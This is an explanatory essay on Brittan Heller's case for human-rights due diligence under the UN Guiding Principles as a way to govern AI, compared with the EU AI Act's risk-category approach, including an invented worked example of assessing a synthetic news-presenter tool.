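# Brittan Heller on human-rights due diligence as a framework for governing AI

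## The UN Guiding Principles and Heller's route to them

Human-rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, acting on, tracking and reporting the harm it may do to human rights. It rests on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles cover every company, and lawyers, consultancies and campaign groups now apply them to those that build or use artificial intelligence. Brittan Heller is one of those lawyers. She prosecuted atrocity crimes, then advised technology companies, and now teaches at Stanford. Under this approach, a company starts with the people its system may harm and works out which of their rights are at risk and how severe the harm could be. The main alternative is risk-based regulation, in which lawmakers sort products or uses by level of risk and set stricter duties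 for the riskier ones. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act.

### Three pillars

John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, wrote the Principles as the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative on business and human rights. In the report that presented them to the UN Human Rights Council, he recounts that he made a single recommendation in June 2008, after three years of research and consultation, which was that the Council support a framework called "Protect, Respect and Remedy". The Council did so unanimously, and Ruggie then spelled out the framework in the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011).

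The duty to "protect" falls on states, which must guard people against abuse by third parties, including companies, by preventing, investigating, punishing and redressing it. This is a duty of conduct, so a state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps. Ruggie recommended a "smart mix" of national and international measures, some mandatory and some voluntary. Under Principle 3, states should enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights. The Principles therefore include legislation and do not rely on self-regulation alone.

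Companies are responsible for "respect", which means they should avoid infringing people's rights and address the harms they are involved in. This responsibility holds whether or not the local government meets its own obligations, and it goes beyond compliance with national law, so a legal product can still fall short. It covers, at a minimum, the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and the two main covenants that codify it) and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. A company cannot offset a failure to respect rights by doing good elsewhere. For example, a developer whose model screens out tenants by race is no less responsible because another of its models helps doctors read scans.

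"Remedy" means putting right a harm, whether by an apology, restitution, compensation, a fine, or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. States must make sure that victims can get a remedy through courts and other bodies, such as labour tribunals and ombudsman offices. Companies should run or join complaint channels, which can be faster and cheaper, but they should not use them to stop people from going to court.

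The Principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them as such. Ruggie wrote in their opening pages that they should not be read as creating new obligations in international law, and his commentary separates the responsibility to respect from legal liability, which national law largely defines. The Principles have still influenced other standards and national laws. Within weeks of their endorsement, key elements were already in the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and in ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, according to the law firm press release Foley Hoag's *Author of U.N. Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to Join* (2011). Some governments have since made due diligence compulsory by law. A company can also cite its due diligence when defending itself against a lawsuit, though Ruggie warned that this would not automatically clear it of liability.

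The 2011 Guiding Principles do not address AI. Yuval Shany reports in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* that the Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights without a vote on 6 October 2026.

### Due diligence, step by step

Principle 17 sets out a cycle of four steps: assess, integrate and act, track, and communicate. A company should begin the cycle as early as possible in a new activity and continue it for as long as the activity lasts. Ordinary risk management covers dangers to the company, such as lawsuits, lost customers or bad press. The company may run the cycle within that process if it also covers dangers to the people affected, including those that would never harm the company.

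*Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025), a set of slides from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), includes the example of a tax-filing chatbot that gives people wrong dates and procedures. What would the cycle require of the company behind the chatbot?

The company would first carry out a human rights impact assessment under Principle 18. Its purpose, according to Ruggie, is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of ...". The company identifies who may be harmed, lists the rights at issue and projects how the product could affect them. For the tax chatbot, the obvious right is access to information. BSR adds that children, older adults and others with little technical experience may be less able to catch a false answer, and under the Principles the company should pay special attention to such groups. It should also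 consult the people affected, directly and in a language they can use. If it cannot, it should consult credible independent experts, including human rights defenders. Under Principle 18, the company should repeat the assessment before a product launch or a major change, when conditions outside the company change, and at regular intervals.

Next the company has to integrate what it has learned and act on it (Principle 19). It must make someone at the right level responsible for addressing the problem, and its budgets and decision-making must allow a response. If the assessors find that the chatbot invents deadlines, but nobody who hears of it can delay the launch, the company has not carried out due diligence.

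Under Principle 20, the company tracks whether its response worked. It needs both numbers and qualitative evidence, and some of the evidence should come from outside the company. For the chatbot, an error rate measured in the laboratory would be a start, but complaints from people who missed a filing date would be more informative.

Last, the company communicates (Principle 21). It should share enough information for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate, and it should report formally where there is a real risk of severe harm. The disclosure should not endanger anyone or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality, though a company could use the confidentiality limit to withhold damaging information.

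The four steps mostly address harm that may still happen. Principle 22 adds remediation for harm that has already happened. A company that finds it has caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. The taxpayer who paid a penalty because of the chatbot should therefore receive a remedy, in addition to the company correcting the chatbot.

A large company will find more problems than it can handle at once. Under Principle 24, it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to undo. The commentary to Principle 14 defines severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediable character (whether anyone can put it right). Likelihood is not part of severity, so a rare harm that nobody can reverse may take priority over a common one that a refund would settle. Severity is also relative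 to the other harms the company has found, so it gives no fixed threshold above which a product counts as dangerous.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

How much a company must do depends on how it is connected to the harm. Ruggie distinguished three kinds of connection. The distinction matters a lot for AI because several companies are usually involved between the training data and the person harmed. BSR lists data suppliers, developers of the underlying model, developers of the application built on it, deployers (the organisations that put the system to use) and individual users. It describes how each can be connected to a harm but does not sort the connections into Ruggie's three kinds. The sorting below follows the wording of Principles 13 and 19.

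A company *causes* a harm when its own conduct brings it about. Suppose a developer collects web pages containing addresses, bank details and passwords, trains a chatbot on them without privacy safeguards, and offers it to the public. The chatbot then gives out those details when users ask about a named person. The developer should stop the leak, prevent another and take part in the remedy.

A company *contributes* to a harm when its conduct is one of the causes. In the tax case, the developer of the underlying model made training choices that lowered its accuracy. Another company built the tax application on that model and, under commercial pressure to release it, skipped the further training that accuracy required. The model's developer has contributed, so it should end its own contribution, share in the remedy, and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. The Principles define leverage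 as a company's ability to change the wrongful conduct of another party that causes harm. Contribution is related to complicity in criminal law, but a company can contribute without meeting the legal test for complicity. Ruggie's commentary gives the prevailing international test for aiding and abetting as knowingly providing practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime.

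A company is *directly linked* to a harm when it has not contributed to it, but a business partner or customer causes it through the company's product. For example, a security agency might buy access to a general-purpose model and, against the developer's terms of use, use it to identify the organisers of lawful protests. Relationships with state bodies count as business relationships, so the developer cannot ignore the harm. It should use any leverage it has and, if that is too little, seek more, perhaps by offering incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might cause. It need not provide a remedy itself, though it may choose to help provide one.

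A developer's leverage depends greatly on how it releases a model. It can suspend the agency's account the same day if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can do very little to cut off the agency's access once it has published the model for anyone to download.

The line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is hard to draw. Ruggie counted omissions among a company's activities, so a developer that left out an obvious safeguard, or ignored months of reports about the agency, may have contributed and may owe a remedy. The Principles contain no formula for deciding when that has happened, and companies have an evident interest in describing themselves as merely linked.

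### From prosecution to technology companies

Heller came to this field from criminal law. She worked on the International Criminal Court's first cases, then joined the US Department of Justice. There she prosecuted genocide and war crimes in the Human Rights and Special Prosecutions Section and managed human trafficking investigations across several countries, according to a 2019 conference biography (ChIPs, *Brittan Heller*). She was also the department's specialist in computer hacking and intellectual property, according to a 2025 biography for a virtual and augmented reality trade show (AWE, *Brittan Heller*). In September 2016 the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights organisation that fights antisemitism, made her its first Director of Technology and Society, based in Silicon Valley, to work with technology companies on online hate (ADL, 2016). The following March it announced a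 centre there to monitor and counter online hate speech, with seed money from the Omidyar Network and Heller as founding director (The Forward, *ADL To Combat Online Hate From Heart Of Silicon Valley*). This became the Center for Technology and Society, where her projects included building AI to study hate speech.

In 2019 Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy chose Heller as one of 15 fellows in its first group on technology and human rights. Her project was on the human rights implications of AI-enabled content moderation in emerging media. The fellowship ran until 2020. Lawfare's *Brittan Heller* describes its result as a human-rights-centred approach to immersive technology (virtual and augmented reality and related devices), biometrics and privacy.

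By 2019 Heller was also counsel at Foley Hoag, a US law firm with a direct connection to the Guiding Principles through Ruggie, who had joined its corporate responsibility practice as a senior adviser in 2011, as the firm announced that summer. Heller worked in the same practice, later called Global Business and Human Rights, and AWE credits her with leading the firm's Global AI Practice Group. She has since left the firm. Atlantic Council's profile *Brittan Heller*, still online in September 2026, lists the post as current, but Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Brittan Heller* lists her as "former counsel", as did an earlier edition of AWE's *Brittan Heller* for a conference in June 2022. Heller is now a lecturer in law at Stanford Law School and a teaching fellow in its master's programme in law, science and technology. Stanford University's *Ms Brittan Kathleen Heller* lists her 2026–27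 courses as a colloquium for that programme and a class on international law and international relations.

Most of Heller's advice to clients is not public. According to her ChIPs biography, she advised companies at Foley Hoag on privacy, freedom of expression, content moderation, disinformation and online extremism. AWE lists Meta, Google, the Council of Europe and the United Nations among her consulting clients. None of the biographies describes a particular piece of advice or what a client did with it. That is normal because a lawyer's advice to clients is confidential, but it means outsiders cannot judge the work by its results.

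Foley Hoag's work for Facebook, now Meta, shows how far the secrecy can reach. In 2020 Facebook commissioned the firm to assess its part in spreading hate speech and incitement to violence in India. More than twenty rights groups complained in an open letter, APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022), that a year and a half had passed without publication, and they cited press reports that Facebook had narrowed the scope. Gare Smith, who chairs the firm's practice, had declined to discuss specifics, citing attorney-client privilege. Meta published a summary in July 2022 and told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to release more. In *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022), Human Rights Watch objected that the summary left out the recommendations and contained no commitment to change anything, and said that refusing to publish the full assessment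 was out of line with the Guiding Principles. Principle 21 may not require full publication, since it calls for enough information to evaluate a company's response and allows for confidentiality. But a summary without recommendations or commitments hardly meets even that standard. Neither the letter nor the Human Rights Watch piece names Heller or connects her with the assessment, so the evidence for her own view of what companies owe the people their technology affects is in her published work.

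## Heller's case for assessing AI by its effects on human rights

Heller's most developed argument is about virtual reality headsets rather than chatbots, and appears in two 2020 pieces that came out of her Harvard fellowship. Heller (2020), in *Reimagining Reality*, argued that content creators, hardware producers and lawmakers should take more care to protect users of virtual reality, because the technology affects body and mind in ways that could create a new class of privacy harms. Heller (2020), in *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep*, a longer law review article, named one such harm, explained why American law did not address it and proposed a framework for preventing it.

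### Biometric psychography

The law review article opens with a player in a headset choosing a red convertible in a racing game. As she runs a virtual hand along the bonnet, her heart speeds up and her pupils widen. The headset records the reaction and what she was looking at. Soon red convertibles appear in her other virtual and online spaces, next to advertisements for car insurance.

Heller called this "biometric psychography", which means collecting data on the body's reactions, and on what triggered them, to work out what a person likes or wants. Ordinary biometrics, such as fingerprint scans, establish who someone is. Here the company usually knows that already from the player's account and payment details.

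Much of the data comes from eye tracking. An infrared camera inside the headset films the eyes so that the device can sharpen the part of the picture the wearer is looking at and blur the rest. The same footage shows where the wearer's gaze lingers and how far the pupils dilate, which is involuntary. Heller wrote that such data could reveal sexual attraction, or signs of illnesses the wearer does not know about. She cites a study in which German scientists found that people's performance in a virtual maze correlated with their risk of developing Alzheimer's disease.

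The evidence for what a player's eyes can reveal is uneven. Heller relied on a magazine article by Avi Bar-Zeev and on podcast interviews for many of these claims, and a correlation across a group of volunteers is far from enough to diagnose one player. But a wrong inference can also cause harm, because an insurer that buys a wrong guess about a customer's brain may still raise her premium.

Heller concluded that the state statutes in force in 2020 mostly did not protect such data. Illinois, whose biometrics law is the most litigated in the country, protected retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the hand or face, plus information based on these that a company uses to identify someone. The way someone's pupils react to a red car does not obviously fit. Texas had a similar list. Washington's definition was broader but covered only data used to identify a specific individual.

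Heller went further and wrote that all these laws cover bodily data only when it is "for authentication purposes". This is too broad, because the phrase comes from Delaware's statute, and the definitions in Illinois and Texas list an iris scan without that condition. Her main point still holds, since the lists leave out most of what a headset records about a person's reactions.

At the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, Heller described two studies of people playing Beat Saber, a game of chopping blocks in time to music (transcript in Digital Watch, *Lightning Talk #136 The Embodied Web*, 2024). In one, Berkeley researchers could pick out one player among 55,000 from the way people tilted their heads and pointed. The other used motion data from the game to infer more than 40 personal attributes, including age, substance use and political affiliation. Heller said she had once doubted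 that privacy law was the right tool, because it protects information that identifies a person and nobody could yet identify people from these data. Now that researchers can, some of the data may fall within existing law, though what a company infers from them may still fall outside it.

She also explained why letting users opt out does not solve the problem. A headset needs eye tracking to calibrate itself and to keep the wearer from feeling sick, so a user who refuses eye tracking cannot use the device. Consent therefore offers little protection, and users depend heavily on what the company chooses to do with the data it has to collect.

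### From privacy to human rights

Heller thought a better privacy law would not be enough because privacy was too narrow a concern, and her reason is clearest in her writing on harassment. She cited a 2018 survey by the research firm The Extended Mind in which 49% of women who used virtual reality reported at least one incident of harassment. Many of them never went back to the virtual space where it happened. A privacy reviewer might find nothing wrong with such a platform, since it could store everyone's data securely while harassment drove women away. A reviewer assessing its effects on human rights would also have to consider equality, freedom of expression and freedom of association.

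Heller took the idea from people already writing about AI. She quoted Mark Latonero, who had argued that AI should at the very least avoid harming fundamental human values, and that international human rights offer a global statement of those values. She added that human rights have a practical advantage because they supply "universally agreed-upon standards in areas with no legislation or regulation". But she thought no single approach would be enough, and proposed a hybrid in which the values would come from human rights and the working methods from privacy practice, in particular "privacy by design", which means building protections into a product from the start.

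In the part of the article headed "A Risk-Based Framework", Heller argues that creators and lawmakers should examine how a technology could harm its users, including risks built into the hardware. The heading is confusing because she does not mean law that sorts products into levels of risk. In setting out the framework, she cites the Universal Declaration and the two main covenants but does not mention the Guiding Principles by name.

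The abstract promises to apply the framework to three scenarios, but the paper instead gives advice to three audiences, which tests the framework less. Heller argued that legislators should extend biometrics laws to the new data, and that sensitive data should stay on the headset wherever possible, so that police would need a warrant for a particular device. She warned legislators to take "extreme care" because the risk of derailing innovation was high. Developers, she wrote, should plan for harassment from the outset. Many platforms had already put a buffer of roughly 12 to 18 inches around each user, a protection companies can build in before anyone complains. She also wanted the industry to agree on what it will not infer from people's bodies, and to consider a moratorium on selling data that users cannot refuse to give if the sale would put their privacy at risk.

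This has much in common with human-rights due diligence. Heller wanted companies to build privacy and human rights into product development "to help them understand risks and provide remedy when harms occur". She did not specify who should carry out the assessment, how often, how the company should rank its findings or what it must publish.

### Generative AI and atrocities

Heller, a former war crimes prosecutor, turned to generative AI in Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities*, part of a symposium on technology and atrocity prevention. She mostly did not ask for bans.

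Heller described three threats. The first is volume. In Venezuela, investigators found a coordinated campaign that used AI-generated news presenters to spread government propaganda across hundreds of videos, at a fraction of the usual cost. The second is propaganda tailored to an individual's beliefs. She cites the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary as a precursor. The third, which seems to worry her most, is the "compositional deepfake", in which someone plants fabricated events with plausible dates among real ones to create a false history. The existence of such fakes also helps the guilty discredit genuine evidence, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Heller wrote that parties before courts had already dismissed genuine evidence of grave violations as AI-generated.

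Heller thought the same technology could help prevent atrocities. It could search social media, news and satellite images for early signs of violence, including in places that few analysts watch. It could also help humanitarian agencies predict where refugees will go and help platforms catch disinformation before it spreads. She concluded that the goal "should not be to restrict generative AI development" but to create frameworks for responsible use that put communities affected by conflict at the centre of decisions.

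Heller still supported legislation. In the same article, she called for criminal penalties for harmful synthetic media, starting with bans on non-consensual sexual imagery, and for technology that detects fakes while respecting people's rights. Her specific recommendations were for governments, international institutions and non-governmental organisations. She mentioned technology companies mainly as partners in a general call to collaborate, and did not set out impact assessments for them.

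Her other public work comes closer to making this case but does not fully make it. At the Internet Governance Forum, she said she had run workshops for national governments and spoken to startups and hardware makers so that individuals would not have to protect themselves on their own. She also said that generative AI can now build a navigable 3D world from a written prompt, so moderators will have to consider the environment as well as what people do and say in it. Her former firm announced that it had carried out a human rights impact assessment of Microsoft's cloud and AI technologies at Microsoft's request (Foley Hoag, 2023), but this is not evidence of Heller's own views.

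### The argument, premise by premise

The case for human-rights due diligence can now be put together, with a note of who supplies each part.

1. New technology can harm people in ways that existing legal categories miss. This is Heller's, and biometric psychography is her example.
2. International human rights provide an agreed standard that applies even where no statute does. This is also Heller's, following Latonero.
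3. The people who build a system can do the most to prevent its harms, and should start early. Heller wrote that developers are closest to the systems and can have the most direct effect on them.
4. A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. This comes from the Guiding Principles.
5. Going through every recognised right turns up harms that a company would otherwise overlook. The consultancy BSR makes this claim for its own method.

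Therefore, companies that build AI should assess its effects on people's human rights, and act on what they find, as the Guiding Principles describe.

The second premise looks the weakest. People can agree that privacy is a right and still disagree about whether a headset maker may keep a week of pupil data. Heller partly concedes this. She wrote that privacy violations are hard to define, and drew on the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who starts from specific activities that cause harm rather than from an abstract definition. The conclusion also depends on companies acting on what they find, and Heller does not show in her writing that they will.

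### How an assessment works on a generative system

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide for staff who work on responsible AI, sets out the procedure that Heller left open. Staff begin by defining the scope, which might be a model, a single feature or one country, and by getting the cooperation of the teams that will have to use the findings. They gather research and test results, interview colleagues and outside experts and, where they can, speak to the people affected.

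The assessors then go through a long list of internationally recognised rights one by one, asking how the system could affect each. They write down specific harms, such as a model leaking personal data from its training set, and drop the rights that the system turns out not to affect. They rank the harms by severity and likelihood. Finally, they decide what to do based on how the company is connected to each harm and how much leverage it has.

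The UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech Project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies, starts from the same idea. According to Stanford University's *The Human Rights Dimensions of Generative AI*, the project holds that generative AI's adverse effects are harms to internationally protected rights, not just to society in general. The project organises its taxonomy of generative AI risks by right, which gives assessors a useful starting list, but BSR warns that assessors who rely solely on ready-made lists are more likely to miss risks.

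BSR also advises assessors to look for cumulative harm from generative AI, because thousands of stereotyped images may do a lot of damage even if one does little. It recommends extra care in places with armed conflict or contentious elections, where severe harm is more likely.

BSR sells such assessments, so its account of their benefits deserves some caution, but it also acknowledges their limits. The method is mostly qualitative and cannot replace technical testing. Because it focuses on individuals, it may miss effects on society as a whole. Outsiders also have little published work to examine. As of February 2025, BSR knew of no company that had published a standalone human rights assessment of an AI product in full.

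### An invented example: the synthetic news presenter

Suppose a company is about to launch a tool that turns a written script into a video of a realistic news presenter. This example and its numbers are invented. The assessors look at a country where the government jails reporters, and they find two main harms.

Some customers will use the tool to publish slanted or careless bulletins, which may mildly mislead 100,000 viewers, for example about how quickly the government is repairing roads. Twenty local journalists plan to use the tool to report without showing their faces. The company keeps each customer's name, payment details and scripts. If the police obtain those records, they can identify the author of each bulletin and detain them.

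The viewers rank far ahead by headcount alone. The assessors could instead score each harm from 1 to 4 on each factor, with 4 the worst.

| Factor | 100,000 viewers mildly misled | 20 journalists exposed to detention |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: how grave is it? | 1 | 4 |
| Scope: how many people? | 4 | 1 |
| How hard is it to put right? | 1 | 4 |
| Severity | 6 | 9 |
| Likelihood | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

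The harm to journalists is more severe because a reporter's year in prison cannot be undone, while a correction can undo most of the harm to viewers. The two harms tie once the assessors add likelihood, but only because adding up the scores treats a very likely nuisance as equal to an unlikely catastrophe. BSR accepts numerical scoring as an aid but says it should not constrain professional judgement. The Guiding Principles put severe and irreversible harms first, so the harm to journalists takes priority.

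The answer would change if the bulletins gave 100,000 people the wrong date for an election. That harm would be grave and impossible to correct after polling day, so the larger group might come first.

The most effective change the company could make is to stop keeping records that connect a named customer with a script, since the police cannot seize records that do not exist. This is close to Heller's advice to leave sensitive data on the headset. The company could also accept payment through an intermediary and delay the launch in that country until the new system works. According to the National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025), companies can carry out these assessments before deployment, when such changes are easiest.

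Viewers still need protection, but a label that traces each video to its maker would lead the police to the journalists as well as help viewers judge the video. Heller addressed this problem in her Just Security article, calling for standards that trace the origin of content without compromising users' privacy and safety. In this case, the label could identify the presenter as synthetic without revealing who made the video.

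After launch, the company would track how many government demands for data it receives and whether outside testers can still identify an anonymous customer. Press freedom groups could tell it about arrests that its own figures would miss. The company would publish a summary of the assessment and the number of government demands, leaving out details that could help the police find anyone.

If a company keeps records it does not need and a journalist is detained because of them, the company has probably contributed to the harm and owes a remedy. It might pay for a lawyer and support the journalist's family, and it should delete the remaining records. A prominent correction on the same channel may be enough for misled viewers.

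Heller described synthetic presenters spreading government propaganda in Venezuela. In 2024, independent journalists there launched a project in which two AI presenters read the news so that reporters did not have to show their faces. A ban on synthetic presenters would have stopped both the propaganda videos and the journalists' bulletins.

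## The case for regulating by category of risk: the EU AI Act

Due diligence leaves each company to find out what harm its product may do. Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, lawmakers decide in advance which uses of AI are dangerous, and a company looks up which risk category its product falls into.

### The argument for sorting by risk

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024), a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, defends this approach but argues that the Act often departs from it. CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology companies, supported the research, which is relevant to his criticism that the Act is too burdensome.

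The argument starts from limited resources. If the law imposed the same duties on a spam filter as on software that decides who gets a loan, either the maker of the spam filter would pay for pointless paperwork or the loan applicant would get too little protection. Matching the duties to the risk avoids both problems. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and regulators can concentrate on systems that score high on that measure. Ebers adds that the approach makes governments set clear priorities and helps them balance a technology's benefits against its risks.

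Fixed categories are also predictable. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can find that use on the Act's list, and so can its customers and a rejected applicant's lawyer. The law requires the company to show that the product meets the rules before selling it, and a public authority can fine the company afterwards if the product does not meet them.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

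Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A developer can break these bans without intending to if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and it has not put reasonable safeguards in place. In her article on atrocities, Heller had called for bans on non-consensual sexual imagery.

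High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Article 6 defines them in two ways. Some are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others have uses in one of eight areas listed in Annex III:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and welfare benefits
- policing
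- migration
- courts and elections

The provider (the Act's term for the developer or seller) must manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9), check its training data (Article 10), keep records (Article 12), give deployers usable instructions (Article 13) and design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14). It must also assess whether the system conforms to these rules before selling it. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside body for this. For most, the provider does this assessment itself, so the check is often weaker than it may appear.

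A provider can also decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Parliament had wanted providers to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object. Mantelero (2025) writes in *The AI Act* that lawmakers dropped that mechanism. The provider now documents its own conclusion and registers the system.

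Article 50 imposes lighter transparency duties. People must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and developers of generative systems must mark their output as artificial. Article 50 would probably cover the synthetic news presenter in the earlier example if the company sold it in the EU. The company would have to mark the videos, but Article 50 would not require it to consider whether the police could identify the journalists. The Act imposes no specific duties on most other AI systems.

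### General-purpose models

During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules to the Act for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Under Article 53, every developer of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must also document the model and inform companies that build on it. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to document it or inform other companies, unless it has systemic risk.

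Ebers objects that this threshold measures the technology rather than the danger of any particular use, and that smaller models can be just as risky. He also reports that France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold.

### Dates and fines

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which had been due to take effect that August. The dates below are from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

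| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of output by generative systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III high-risk systems, and Article 27 |
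| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the two bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Even after the new dates, a provider can keep selling a high-risk model that was already on the market, as long as it does not significantly change the design. So there is no record yet of how well the Act's most important checks work.

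The Act as published in 2024 sets the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures in each case.

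The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

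### Article 27: who must assess the effect on rights

The Act comes closest to human-rights due diligence in Article 27, which requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, need an assessment for any Annex III system except those used to run critical infrastructure. Banks, insurers and other private deployers need one only for systems that assess people's creditworthiness or that set prices and assess risk in life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt.

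The deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm they may suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer must send the results to the national market surveillance authority and update them if the facts change. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the provider. The European Commission opened a draft questionnaire for comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to use the final version.

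Suppose a city council and a supermarket chain buy the same program for ranking job applicants. The council must carry out the assessment but the supermarket does not have to, although a biased ranking would harm applicants to both in the same way. Article 27 also does not cover deployers of AI in Annex I products or of AI that is not high-risk.

It does not apply to developers as such. Article 9 still requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for risks to fundamental rights, so the supermarket's applicants have some protection. But the provider cannot know how each customer will use the program. Article 9 also does not cover developers of systems outside the high-risk list, whereas the responsibility to respect rights under the Guiding Principles covers every company.

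Mantelero explains that the Parliament's version of the duty covered deployers of all Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure. It also required larger deployers to involve representatives of the people affected and give them six weeks to respond. The final text narrowed the duty and dropped this consultation. In the 2024 text, the 3% fine covers breaches of deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not the assessment duty under Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

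### Is the Act really based on risk?

Ebers thinks the Act is often not risk-based enough. Its categories came from political bargaining and were based on little evidence. The Commission admitted in 2021 that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers. The Act excludes military AI, yet its list of high-risk uses covers harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicate records, unless the provider shows that an exemption applies.

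He would prefer to classify systems case by case. That would be more accurate but would lose much of the predictability that makes categories attractive. A company could no longer learn its duties from a list, and regulators with few staff would have many more classifications to argue about.

Ebers also objects that the Act doesn't account for the benefits of AI. An opaque medical system may diagnose patients more accurately than one that doctors can interpret, and he finds it unclear whether the Act permits that trade-off. He overstates the general point, because Article 7 requires the Commission to consider a system's likely benefits when it amends the high-risk list. Another of his complaints is that companies face two sets of rules for the same product. Lawmakers have since partly addressed this with a 2026 amendment that moved AI in machinery largely under the EU's existing machinery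 law.

His hardest argument for the Act's defenders to answer is that risk is a poor way to protect rights. Risk analysis typically adds up effects across society, so a benefit to many can hide a grave harm to one person. He also objects that it treats violations as matters of degree, when an act either violates a right or does not. This second point is less convincing, because courts routinely weigh how far a measure intrudes on privacy, and for what purpose, before they decide whether it is unlawful.

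### Does the Act protect rights?

Critics who put human rights first reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue that the Act undermines its protection of human rights by moving away from the rights-based approach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Leufer and Hidvegi worked on AI policy at the digital rights group Access Now, and Zornetta is a doctoral candidate in law at UCLA.

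Mantelero, a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, draws the same contrast. Under the GDPR, an organisation must judge whether its use of personal data poses a high risk, so the law covers dangers that legislators didn't foresee, whereas the AI Act relies on a closed list of high-risk uses. In Mantelero's reading, the GDPR also keeps data processing off the market if it poses a high risk to rights, while the AI Act lets providers sell risky systems once they have reduced the risk to an "acceptable" level. The Act gives individuals few rights they can invoke themselves, mainly the right to complain to an authority (Article 85) and to receive an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86).

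Mantelero would keep risk assessment but objects that the Act contains three kinds that do not fit together: the Commission's when it lists high-risk uses, the provider's before sale and the deployer's under Article 27. He proposes common criteria for all three, a method written by an EU supervisory body, and technical standards limited to safety and security. He argues that standards bodies lack experience of fundamental rights, are dominated by business and are not transparent enough. The transparency concern has since gained official support in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which records a request to the Commission on this point.

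Mantelero has also written his own method. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) advises EU-funded researchers and traces the roots of such assessments from the UN Guiding Principles to the AI Act. His method is not official guidance on Article 27. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. This avoids the false tie in the news presenter example.

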